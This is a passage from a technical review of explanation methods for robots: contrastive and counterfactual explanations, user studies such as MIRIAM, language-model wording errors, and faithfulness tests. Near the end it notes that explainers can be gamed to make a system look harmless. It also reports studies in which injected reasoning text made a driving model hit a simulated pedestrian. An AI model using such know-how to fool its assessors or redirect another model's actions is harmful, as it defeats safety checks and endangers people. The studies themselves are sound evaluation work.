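This requires more access than a black-box method, but less than full access to the software. The program needs the structure of the tree, a list of what each task reads and changes, and a model of how the variables in the robot's surroundings affect one another. It can treat the tasks as black boxes by running them with altered inputs. The tasks must be deterministic, which Love and colleagues think is probably the method's biggest limitation.

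The method was tested by changing one variable at the start of a simulation and checking whether the explanations included it. In 1,800 comparisons on random trees, the change affected the robot's behaviour 687 times, and the method found the variable every time. It also found the variable in all 196 such cases with a larger tree, which controlled a robot running a memory exercise. Answers for the larger tree took half a second on average.

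These perfect scores show that the search works when the causal model is right. The researchers built the model of the exercise from the same rules as the simulation, whereas a warehouse engineer would have to work out the causal links and might miss some. Love and colleagues show that a missing link can hide a true cause. In the memory exercise, the program also returned an average of almost ten explanations per question, and as many as 37, so someone would still have to choose among them.

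### A human study of contrastive explanations

An explanation can be shortened by leaving out reasons that apply equally to the action and its alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for belief-desire-intention agents, programs that choose plans according to explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. When asked why it did not fetch someone else's card, the agent gives only two: it has its own card, and it prefers to use it. The method reads these reasons from the agent's tree of goals and plans, so it is model-specific.

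Winikoff then tested whether people benefit from the shorter answers. Participants read about a search-and-rescue drone and a pancake-making robot, with three situations for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. Winikoff kept 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

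At the end, all the participants compared the two types of explanation. They preferred the contrastive version in the first two situations and the full version in the next two, with no significant preference in the last two. In the third situation, for example, they may have preferred the full version because the contrastive one only compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who had never thought of tossing it would miss that information. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

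Contrastive explanations had a clearer effect on trust. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Both differences were statistically significant, though the one for the drone only narrowly ($p=0.042$). In one of the six situations, people who saw contrastive explanations also felt they understood the system better, and in two they were more confident that it had acted correctly. With that many tests, one or two of these results could be due to chance. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly.

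The explanations did not clearly help. The group without explanations had median trust scores of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group. In two situations, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations can reduce trust.

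Both systems were meant to be trustworthy, so in this study higher trust was a good result. The experiment cannot show whether a contrastive explanation would help an operator notice that a robot is wrong, for example because someone entered its width incorrectly.

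## Choosing what to say, when and in what words

An attribution method produces a list of scores, and a search for counterfactuals can return dozens of answers to one question. The operator at the warehouse door needs a sentence or two. Getting there takes four steps:

1. Select the causes worth mentioning. The halt depended on the gap, the entered width, the margin, the door frame and the fact that the robot had a job at all.
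2. Put them in order. The largest score usually comes first, but the operator may prefer to start with a cause that someone can fix.
3. State how confident the explainer is in each cause.
4. Phrase the result, for example: "The gap is 90 cm wide. I need 94 because my settings give my width as 84."

Each step can add an error that was not in the scores. For example, if the first step keeps only the gap, the operator sends a worker to move the pallet and nobody checks the settings.

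Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested what people want an explanation to say. They asked 33 people from universities to rate explanations of odd behaviour by an imagined kitchen robot. In one case, the robot was supposed to load cups into the dishwasher but drove there without them, because the door was closed and it could not open it with its hands full. Explanations that gave only the key circumstances scored highest for usefulness, at 4.38 out of 5. The score fell to 4.06 if the explanation added an unnecessary action, and to 3.88 if it listed the robot's current beliefs at length. Explanations that gave only the robot's overall goal scored 1.59, so "I am delivering an order" would be a poor answer to someone asking why a robot has stopped.

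### The MIRIAM study

MIRIAM is a chat program that answers operators' questions about underwater vehicles. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University developed it with SeeByte, whose software was also the subject of the 2023 surrogate study. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes how it answers "why" and "why not" questions.

An expert watched recorded missions and explained aloud why the vehicle behaved as it did. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree. For example, one part of the tree lists reasons for a vehicle to spiral upwards, such as getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth. When an operator asks a question, the program compares the tree with the mission's status and history, finds the reasons that could apply and calculates a confidence for each. It then words the answer using templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps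 for names and values.

This method needs no access to the vehicle's code, and it could also describe a learned policy. But the tree contains what the expert believes about the software, so it repeats the expert's mistakes. If an expert has only ever seen the warehouse robot stop for pallets, the tree will not include the wrongly entered outline. A surrogate instead learns from the vehicle's own records, so engineers can measure its fidelity.

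MIRIAM labels a reason "high confidence" above 80%, "medium" from 40% to 80% and "low" below 40%. If only one reason can be true, two equally likely reasons both get "medium" and three equally likely reasons all get "low". The labels change as data arrive. In one example, the program first gives two reasons with medium confidence, then confirms one of them with high confidence after the vehicle reaches its survey area. An earlier paper, *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), reports informal feedback that words such as "likely" may reduce users' confidence in the system. A firm that uses such labels should check its own records to see whether more than 80% of its "high" answers were right.

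### How many reasons, and in how much detail

The study compared versions of MIRIAM that differed in soundness (the depth of detail in each reason) and completeness (the number of reasons). The 21 participants all worked in software for underwater vehicles. Each saw one version, with seven people per version. They watched three videos and rated their understanding after each one on a scale from 1 to 7.

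| Version | First answer to "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 m | 5.31 | 76.7% |
| One detailed reason | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data | 5.00 | 68.4% |
| Several brief reasons | It is getting a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth | 5.86 | 72.0% |

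People rated their understanding significantly higher when given several brief reasons than when given either alternative. There were no significant differences in trust, satisfaction or whether people thought the explanations were worth reading. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had proposed that this type of explanation would increase trust and therefore adoption, but their study does not support the claim about trust.

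The result for understanding is also weaker than it looks. With 21 people each counted once, the test statistic for the overall score could reach 17.8 only if the three groups' scores barely overlapped, but they overlapped a great deal. The test therefore seems to have counted each person three times, once per video. The ratings also measure how well people thought they understood the vehicle, and nobody checked whether they were right.

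The version with one reason caused a problem in the second video, where new data changed the most likely reason. For people who had seen only one reason, the new one contradicted it, while the others had already seen the new reason in a list. By the last video, however, the people who saw one detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work. The ranking could be different over a longer mission.

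The terms soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth") come from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013). They tested explanations of a music recommender on 17 people without a computing background, and three of the four best scores for understanding came from people who saw explanations high in both. When soundness was very low, people found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them.

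This result and MIRIAM's appear to conflict because the two studies reduced soundness in different ways. Kulesza and colleagues replaced the recommender's real reasoning with a much simpler model, which made the explanation less true. MIRIAM's brief answers left out detail that specialists probably already knew, without becoming less true. A firm can therefore shorten "I am getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey" for experienced staff, but it should be careful about replacing the real reason with a simpler one.

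### Fixed templates and language models

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues chose templates because their customers, such as the military and energy firms, did not want the wording to vary. Staff and assessors can read every template before the robot goes into service. A templated explanation can still contain a false cause if the explainer supplies one, but the template cannot introduce another.

The drawback of templates is the work needed to write them. If a warehouse robot has 12 possible causes for a halt, and staff ask three kinds of question in four languages, the firm needs 144 templates. Each new cause adds 12 more. The robot also cannot answer questions that nobody foresaw.

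A language model can answer unforeseen questions, but it may get the scores wrong. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested models that turned Shapley scores for predictions about people into prose. Every model reported at least 90% of the input values correctly on every dataset. Ranking the inputs by importance was harder. Mistral Large got between 72% and 85% of the ranks right, depending on the dataset, and sometimes described favourable inputs as risks. More expensive models made fewer such mistakes.

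An explanation that invents a cause is worse than one that ranks causes in the wrong order. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to explain robot failures invented explanations in unfamiliar surroundings. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which concerns credit decisions, warns that a fluent but unfounded reason can persuade people more than the correct one. An operator who has to act within seconds has little time to notice that a reason is unfounded.

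Engineers can reduce these risks in several ways:

- They can give the model only the few most important causes and forbid it to add numbers, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes.
- They can check the text afterwards. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the finished text, and the system compares them with the original scores.
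- They can let another program decide the content. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) uses a formal knowledge base to select the facts about an inspection task, and the language model only phrases them.
- They can summarise each sensor's data in words first. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) found that this worked better than giving a model raw data from several sensors, although the system was slow.

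These measures check the text against the scores, so they will not catch a cause that the scores themselves got wrong.

Generated explanations can also be as useful as scripted ones. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), people who read either kind were better at identifying a simulated robot's faults than people who read none, and the two kinds worked about equally well. With only 12 to 15 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds.

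### The 2024 language-model study

In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) trained language models to explain simulated marine vehicles. They recorded the vehicles' states and behaviours in three types of mission. GPT-3.5 then wrote questions and answers about these records, producing 8,051 training examples. The answers were causal ("why"), counterfactual ("what if") or contrastive ("why not").

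The researchers fine-tuned three small open models, each with about seven billion parameters. The best was Mistral, with a content accuracy of about 0.98. It had already reached 0.98 before fine-tuning, when it saw only two examples, so the training mainly brought its wording closer to GPT-3.5's. The measure is also generous:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct references}+\text{tokens that are not references}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

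Mistral's causal answers had a token accuracy of 0.978, where a token is a word or part of a word. Ordinary words such as "the" count as correct, so the errors are in references, which are mentions of something like a speed, heading or behaviour. The average causal answer in the dataset has 42 tokens, so this accuracy leaves about one wrong reference per answer. The study's stricter measure, the share of references that match the vehicle's recorded state, was 0.884. Neither measure tests whether the stated cause was the real one.

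In a separate experiment, 21 people from the robotics industry and universities watched recorded missions with explanations and answered questions about what was happening. Each question had three answers to choose from, so guessing would get about 33% right.

| Style | All questions | Vehicle's internal state | Positions and surroundings | Reasons for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 76% | 68% | 47% | 100% |
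| Contrastive | 70% | 36% | 78% | 76% |
| Counterfactual | 60% | 56% | 77% | 55% |

The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show how much they added. Participants could see the vehicle moving on the screen and might have beaten 33% without reading anything. The differences between styles are also uncertain, because each style's percentage is based on about 63 answers and the causal style beat the contrastive one by four. The causal explanations appeared as captions, while participants had to select questions to see the other two styles, so the presentation may have mattered as much as the content.

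The participants also chose between explanations of three situations. For each situation, they saw two expert-written templates and one explanation from a language model, without knowing which was which. Templates received 70% of the choices and the language model 15%. In most of the remaining cases, people liked all the explanations equally. Two of the three options were templates, so random choices would have favoured them by two to one. The actual ratio was almost five to one, so people seem to have preferred templates, though by less than the raw percentages suggest.

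### When to explain

Unwanted explanations distract people. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched videos of robots in seven types of situation and rated possible robot responses, such as apologising, asking for help or explaining why. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except the one in which the robot was working normally and successfully.

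The kitchen study by Wang and colleagues suggests that surprise drives this demand. For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and stated whether they wanted an explanation. The 120 answers fit the formula

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=0.22\times 3.30^{\,s}$$

where $s$ is the surprise rating and $p$ is the probability of wanting an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplies the odds by 3.3. The formula gives 42% for people who were not surprised at all, 71% for a rating of 2 and 89% for a rating of 3. These people were reading about an imaginary robot and had no other work to do. A busy operator would probably want fewer explanations.

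Wang and colleagues also propose a simple trigger for explanations. The robot keeps a list of the actions a user expects to follow each action. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it. At the warehouse door, the robot would explain its first halt after driving but treat every later one as expected, even if a pallet caused the first halt and a wrong setting caused the next. To avoid this, the list would need to record the cause as well as the action.

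A robot can also explain a failure before it happens. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people videos of a robot putting screws into gearbox kits. One version said only "I could not complete my task." A second named the failed step after failing. A third continuously checked the conditions for success, such as whether the tray was within reach, and gave a warning with the reason as soon as one was no longer met. The table shows how many viewers identified the true cause.

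| Problem | No explanation | Failed step, afterwards | Reason, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The early warnings worked best, but they also contained more information, so the study cannot separate the effect of timing from that of content. The empty bin shows how much content matters. After hearing that the robot had not been able to detect a screw, 52% of viewers wrongly concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to see. Only 5% of those who heard no explanation made that mistake. The message was true, but it described the failed step without giving the reason for it. "No valid path" at the warehouse door also leaves out the reason.

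An early warning at the door could save the minutes that the robot spends on recovery behaviours, but it could also interrupt the operator over a problem that the robot would have solved by itself. One viewer thought it sensible for a robot to try recovering by itself first. The warehouse's records show how often recovery succeeds, which can help in deciding when the robot should warn the operator.

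### Choosing which part of the robot answers

A working robot may have several explainers, each suited to a different part of its software, while the operator asks only one question. HEXAR, the add-on by Love and colleagues, selects one explainer to answer it. They tested it on a TIAGo robot in a studio apartment with five explainers:

| Part of the robot | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the instruction, the plan and any errors |
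| Navigation | A language model reads filtered Nav2 logs |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model searches for counterfactuals |
| Speech | A template reports that a sentence took too long |
| Pizza recommender | LIME finds the most important ingredient |

To choose an explainer, HEXAR first checks the latest plan. If the plan is invalid, HEXAR uses the planner's explainer, and if a skill such as navigation has failed, it uses that skill's explainer. If the robot has reported no failure, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

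The researchers tested HEXAR in 20 staged situations, including a blocked path and a robot still plugged into its charger. They gave three versions of the task in each situation and asked three questions about each version. HEXAR picked the right one of its five explainers for 179 of the 180 questions. The researchers also compared its answers with those of a single language model that read all the data, and with those of a system that ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

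| | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer includes the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Answer includes a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| True cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The merged answer from all the explainers usually included the true cause but often added a false one. For instance, when the robot could not move because it was charging, the merged answer correctly mentioned the charger but also included a nonexistent fault in the plan. Using fewer explainers made the answers faster and more accurate.

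The robot chose the wrong explainer once. The planner had left out a trip to the living room, but when asked why it had not gone there, the robot consulted its navigation explainer, which had no relevant information. The first stage of the selection cannot help in such cases, because a robot that executes a bad plan perfectly reports no failure.

Three of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and disagreed on about 1% of the judgements. They had also chosen the situations and built the explainers, so accuracy could be lower on faults they did not foresee. They have not yet tested whether the answers help users.

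*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) avoids the problem of selection by sending all the robot's information to one place. A belief-desire-intention agent makes the high-level decisions, and an explainer stores the sensor data, the agent's beliefs and the plans it chose. The agent and explainer together answer every question. Neural networks handle only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images.

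One example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. If it skips a waypoint, it can explain that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way and show a picture of it, which would help the operator spot a false reading. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go somewhere. The agent then does a "dry run", evaluating the instruction without moving, and the explainer reports which rule prevents the move, such as the minimum distance from a storage drum. A warehouse engineer could use the same function to ask, before the robot encounters a 90-centimetre gap, why it can't pass through one.

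Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented their design when they presented it, so nobody has measured how well it works. The design is also not model-agnostic, because the agent's reasoning has to be readable and the dry run requires changes to the agent. They argue that engineers should design explanations into a robot from the start, which a supplier can do but a firm that has already bought a closed robot cannot.

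### Explaining across a weak link under water

Radio does not carry far under water, so distant vehicles communicate by sound. Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018), in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, tested MIRIAM with a real vehicle in a Scottish sea loch. The vehicle's acoustic modem had a maximum range of 3,500 metres and sent at most 13.9 kilobits per second. A small boat received the signals and relayed them by Wi-Fi to a control room on land.

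At that speed, a 200-character explanation takes about a tenth of a second to send, while a 500-kilobyte camera image supporting it takes almost five minutes. MIRIAM avoids sending either on request by storing the vehicle's status reports in a database on land and answering questions from there, so it can reply even when the vehicle is out of contact. The reply can only reflect the reports that have arrived, which is one reason for stating confidence.

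The trials also showed that MIRIAM's program for finding vehicles could not handle a real vehicle that lost and regained contact. Its developers had tested it only with simulated vehicles that were always in contact. Differences in message format also affected the position that MIRIAM reported.

*Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (Rahmati, Arjula and Pompili, 2019) describes a way to save bandwidth in which the vehicle and the control centre predict each other's actions and transmit only when something unpredictable happens. This resembles explaining only surprising actions, and it has a similar weakness. If the link fails, the operator hears the same silence as when everything is going to plan, so the vehicle should also send a short signal at fixed intervals.

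There is little field evidence on such interfaces. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024), a survey, found that many studies rely on simulations or small groups of users and rarely report standard measures from real operations.

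## Checking that an explanation is true of the robot

A clear, timely explanation can still name the wrong cause. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation identifies what caused the robot's behaviour. Engineers often measure a surrogate model's fidelity instead, meaning how closely its outputs match the robot's, because they can calculate it from logs alone, but a surrogate with 100% fidelity can still be unfaithful.

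Suppose the warehouse logs cover 1,000 approaches to the door. In 60 of them, a pallet had made the gap too narrow and the robot stopped. Site rules require anyone who leaves a pallet there to switch on an amber lamp. The planner receives only laser data, so the lamp cannot affect it. A surrogate trained on these logs could learn to predict a stop from the gap or from the lamp:

| Gap | Lamp | Approaches in the logs | Robot | Gap rule predicts | Lamp rule predicts |
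|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | On | 60 | Stops | Stop | Stop |
| Wide | Off | 940 | Drives | Drive | Drive |
| Narrow | Off | 0 | Stops | Stop | Drive |
| Wide | On | 0 | Drives | Drive | Stop |

Both rules have a fidelity of 100% because the last two situations never occurred. An operator who believes the lamp rule will switch off the lamp and wonder why the robot still doesn't move. The false explanation in the marine study came with a wrong prediction, which a comparison with the logs could expose, but the lamp rule makes no wrong predictions until someone forgets the lamp.

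*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a real dispute of this kind. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated it with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the imitation could predict COMPAS scores well even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

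### Fidelity on new and rare cases

The first test is still fidelity, measured on trips that the engineers kept out of training. They should hold back whole trips, count rare behaviours separately and allow for small numbers. If the surrogate gets all $n$ examples of a rare behaviour right, the highest error rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 20 examples, this is 14%. A perfect score on 20 emergency stops is therefore compatible with one wrong prediction in seven.

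Passing the test shows that the surrogate predicts well in situations like those in the logs. It does not show which inputs the robot uses, and it gives little evidence about unfamiliar situations. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) cites the finding that models fitted to the same data, with similarly good test results, make different predictions outside the range of that data. For the lamp rule, putting down a pallet with the lamp off would supply the missing rows of the table.

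### Deletion and insertion

D-Deletion, the measure by Andres and colleagues, is a version of the deletion test, which works for any feature attribution. If $v_k$ is the output after the removal of the $k$ highest-scoring inputs, the average height of the resulting curve is

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{v_{k-1}+v_k}{2}$$

A low value of $A$ is good. In the earlier example with a chair, a bin and a wall, the three objects together pushed the path 1.4 metres off its route. Removing the chair first leaves 0.2 metres and removing the bin next leaves none, so $A$ is 0.30. The reverse order gives 0.83. Insertion starts from an empty scene and adds the objects in order of their scores, so a high value is good. On this measure, the correct ranking gets 0.83 and the reversed one gets 0.30.

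A pass shows that removing the top-ranked inputs in this way strongly affects this output. The test usually replaces the removed inputs with the same free space or grey patch that the explainer used, so it misses the same things the explainer does. It also cannot find a cause that was not on the list, such as the wrongly entered outline.

### Stability under small changes

Two nearly identical situations should usually have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this by searching near an input $x$ for the change that alters the explanation most:

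$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of scores and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Suppose shifting a laser scan by 1 centimetre barely moves the robot's path but changes the chair's score from 0.9 to 0.5 and the bin's from 0.4 to 0.8. The ratio is 0.57 per centimetre. No particular value counts as good, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the measure only to compare methods.

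LIME and SHAP (a widely used method for estimating Shapley values) gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Adding slight noise to images of handwritten digits hardly changed the network's confidence, but it dramatically changed some explanations, including LIME's. Overall, the model-agnostic methods were less stable than those that use the network's gradients.

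An unstable explanation can be correct. If the gap grows from 93.9 to 94.1 centimetres, the planner changes its decision, and the explanation should change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that someone debugging a model may want to see its erratic influences as well as its steady ones.

Stability also does not show that an explanation is true. An explainer that always names the pallet as the cause is perfectly stable, even when the cause is something else. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that, for one variant of LIME, the guaranteed limit on instability is inversely proportional to the width of the perturbations, so doubling the width halves the limit. But an explanation made with wider perturbations averages over a larger range of situations and may fit the operator's own situation less well.

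### Agreement between methods

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also found that LIME and SHAP often contradicted each other when explaining the neural network. Such conflicts can arise without any calculation error when the methods treat missing inputs differently, as in the earlier example with a laser and a depth camera. The Smith Institute's *Bridging the gap between explainable AI in academia and industry* calls replacing missing inputs independently "true to the model" and inferring them from the other inputs "true to the data".

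Agreement between two explainers is convincing only if their errors are independent. Suppose each names one of five possible causes and is wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong causes, both are right in 64% of cases and both name the same wrong cause in 1%, so an answer they share is right about 98% of the time. But if both receive a costmap and neither can vary the robot's outline, they will make the same mistake. Comparing LIME with a person's inspection of the settings would be a better check than comparing it with SHAP.

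### Planting a known cause

The tests so far don't require anyone to know the true cause. Engineers can create a case where they do know it:

1. Build a simple rule into a test robot, such as "halt if the battery is below 30%".
2. Record halts that the rule causes and halts with other causes, some of them also at low battery.
3. Ask the explainer about each halt, with no more access than it will have in service.
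4. Count how often it names the battery in each group.

The hit rate is the share of rule-caused halts for which the explainer names the battery, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other halts for which it names the battery. An explainer that names the battery in 45 of 50 rule-caused halts has a high hit rate, but if it also does so in 40 of 50 other halts, it barely distinguishes between the two kinds of halt. A related check is to run the explainer on an untrained network. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

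A buyer who cannot change the software can still test the explainer by deliberately entering a wrong setting. If the firm enters the 70-centimetre robot as 84 centimetres wide and the explainer keeps attributing the robot's behaviour to pallets, the explainer would have missed the real fault too. Passing the test shows that the explainer can find causes of the kind planted, but it may still miss behaviour that depends on many inputs to a trained network.

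### What the impossibility results rule out

Hit rates and false-alarm rates are also the terms of a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A user looks at an input's score and decides whether changing that input a little would change the output. The theorem shows that no rule for reading the score can guarantee a hit rate above its worst-case false-alarm rate. A coin toss does equally well. It applies under these conditions:

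- The scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output for a set of comparison cases. If the output is a sum of separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements, but LIME in general does not.
- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the comparison cases include values further away.
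- The system could be any of a rich class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size. The result doesn't hold for systems known to be linear.

A Shapley value of zero does not show that an input is irrelevant. Suppose a robot's speed depends only on its distance from an obstacle. It drives at 0.5 metres per second when the distance is 1 metre, and its average speed over all recorded distances is also 0.5 metres per second. At 1 metre, the distance then has a Shapley value of $0.5-0.5=0$, whether the speed stays constant around that point or rises steeply there.

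The theorem concerns guarantees, so scores could still be right most of the time in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

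*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit that applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring such inputs as a group. For the warehouse robot, this favours scoring the whole pallet over scoring each laser reading that hits it.

A user who asks whether an input mattered should therefore specify a change to that input, then have someone make it and rerun the software. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated queries can reveal whether an input mattered when scores cannot. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. At 10 milliseconds per query, that takes just over three minutes. Their guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how sharply the output can change, so it doesn't cover a planner that suddenly refuses gaps below 94 centimetres. An engineer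 can still find that threshold to within a centimetre with 31 queries, by trying every whole-centimetre width from 80 to 110.

### Why certifiers need other evidence

A developer can design a system so that perturbation-based explainers make it look harmless. An assessor should therefore never accept an explanation as proof that a robot ignores what it should ignore, especially if the supplier produced the explanation. An explanation that exposes a fault is useful because the assessor can reproduce the fault. If an explanation exposes no fault, the assessor still needs evidence that does not depend on the explainer, such as the source code, trials with real obstacles, or a separate safety scanner.

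### Rudin's case for readable systems

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the robot 90% of the time gives a wrong account in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. For high-stakes decisions, she wants engineers to start with models that people can read.

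She also disputes that this reduces accuracy. She finds little difference between complex and simple models when the inputs are meaningful quantities. In a project predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to understand the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions by more than that.

Another of her points applies to the doorway example. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of all forms contain a mistake. By the same arithmetic, a robot with 100 settings, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, has a 63% chance of at least one wrong setting. People can find such a mistake more easily in a system they can read than in a black box with an explainer, where they have two systems to debug.

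Her logical argument is strongest against surrogates that claim to describe the whole robot, but it does not refute every explanation from outside. For example, "The robot would have accepted a gap of 94 centimetres" leaves out almost everything about the planner, but it is true if someone has run the planner with that gap and it accepted the gap.

One reply, from *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), is that owners of inaccessible or legacy systems can only add explanations afterwards. Rudin concedes that firms profit from keeping their models secret and sees no remedy except policy. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making suppliers report how well readable models perform. A large buyer could write the reporting requirement into a contract without waiting for a law.

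Learned perception is a harder case because Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from data in which each input is meaningful, unlike single pixels. She argues that designers can make vision systems readable in some ways without losing accuracy, but acknowledges that readability is much harder to define there. Even a readable format can become too large to read, as with the drone decision trees with 1,800 leaves.

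Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing and expertise, but argues that a flawed model costs more when the stakes are high. The cost of a redesign per robot depends on how many robots it covers. If a redesign costs €500,000, a supplier with 1,000 robots in service would spend €500 per robot, while a firm with ten would spend €50,000 per robot.

Rudin's position is the better one for new software that works with a few meaningful numbers, such as speed limits, rules for giving way, dispatching, and the function that stops a robot near people. Explanations from outside are the realistic choice for camera-based recognition, vision-language-action models, and robots that a firm has already bought. Many robots contain both kinds of software, and a readable stopping rule is only as reliable as the detector that supplies its input.

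### Whether robots act on the reasons they give

Some vision-language-action models write a reason before they move, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", which looks like the robot's own explanation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such reasoning in driving, finds that benchmarks usually test the driving but not whether the reasoning is faithful. Several studies from 2026 do test faithfulness, by comparing the reason with the movement or by replacing the reason and observing whether the movement changes.

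| Model | Movement matches the stated reason | Effect of changing the reason's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ORION (driving) | 74–100%, for speed | No greater than shuffling its words |
| AutoVLA (driving) | 187 of 202 scenes, for left or right | Mostly smaller than deleting the text |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (driving) | 13–100% for speed, 71 of 155 scenes for left or right | Brakes for invented obstacles |
| DeepThinkVLA (robot arm) | 9% of intentions to grasp or release | No detectable change in success |

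In the two models whose movements best match their words, the meaning of the words has little effect on the movements. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave ORION a text that made it brake, which shortened its predicted path by 0.44 metres on average. The same text with its words shuffled shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's words and movements probably agree because both depend on the same camera images.

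Alpamayo 1.5's driving often matched its stated reasons less well, partly because it kept writing "slow down" after it had already slowed. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues inserted a reason about a nonexistent car, it travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. When they inserted a claim that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped without the claim. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane. The simulator differed from Alpamayo's training data, which probably exaggerated the influence of the text.

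Faithfulness can also differ between kinds of statement. Using recorded real driving, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the side it had named in only 46% of scenes. Some of these scenes involved slight nudges, which a bend in the road might mask. Even so, an operator could not have used the model's statements to predict whether it would go left or right.

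*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the robot arm's stated intentions with the movement of its gripper. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Some intentions may have referred to a later step, but that does not explain the opposite movements. The arm completed 86% of its tasks with its own reasoning, 90% when gibberish replaced the reasoning and 91% with no reasoning, differences small enough to be chance. But the result depends on the task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found that when the goal was clear only from the instruction and that instruction was corrupted, restoring the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the same model's lost success rate.

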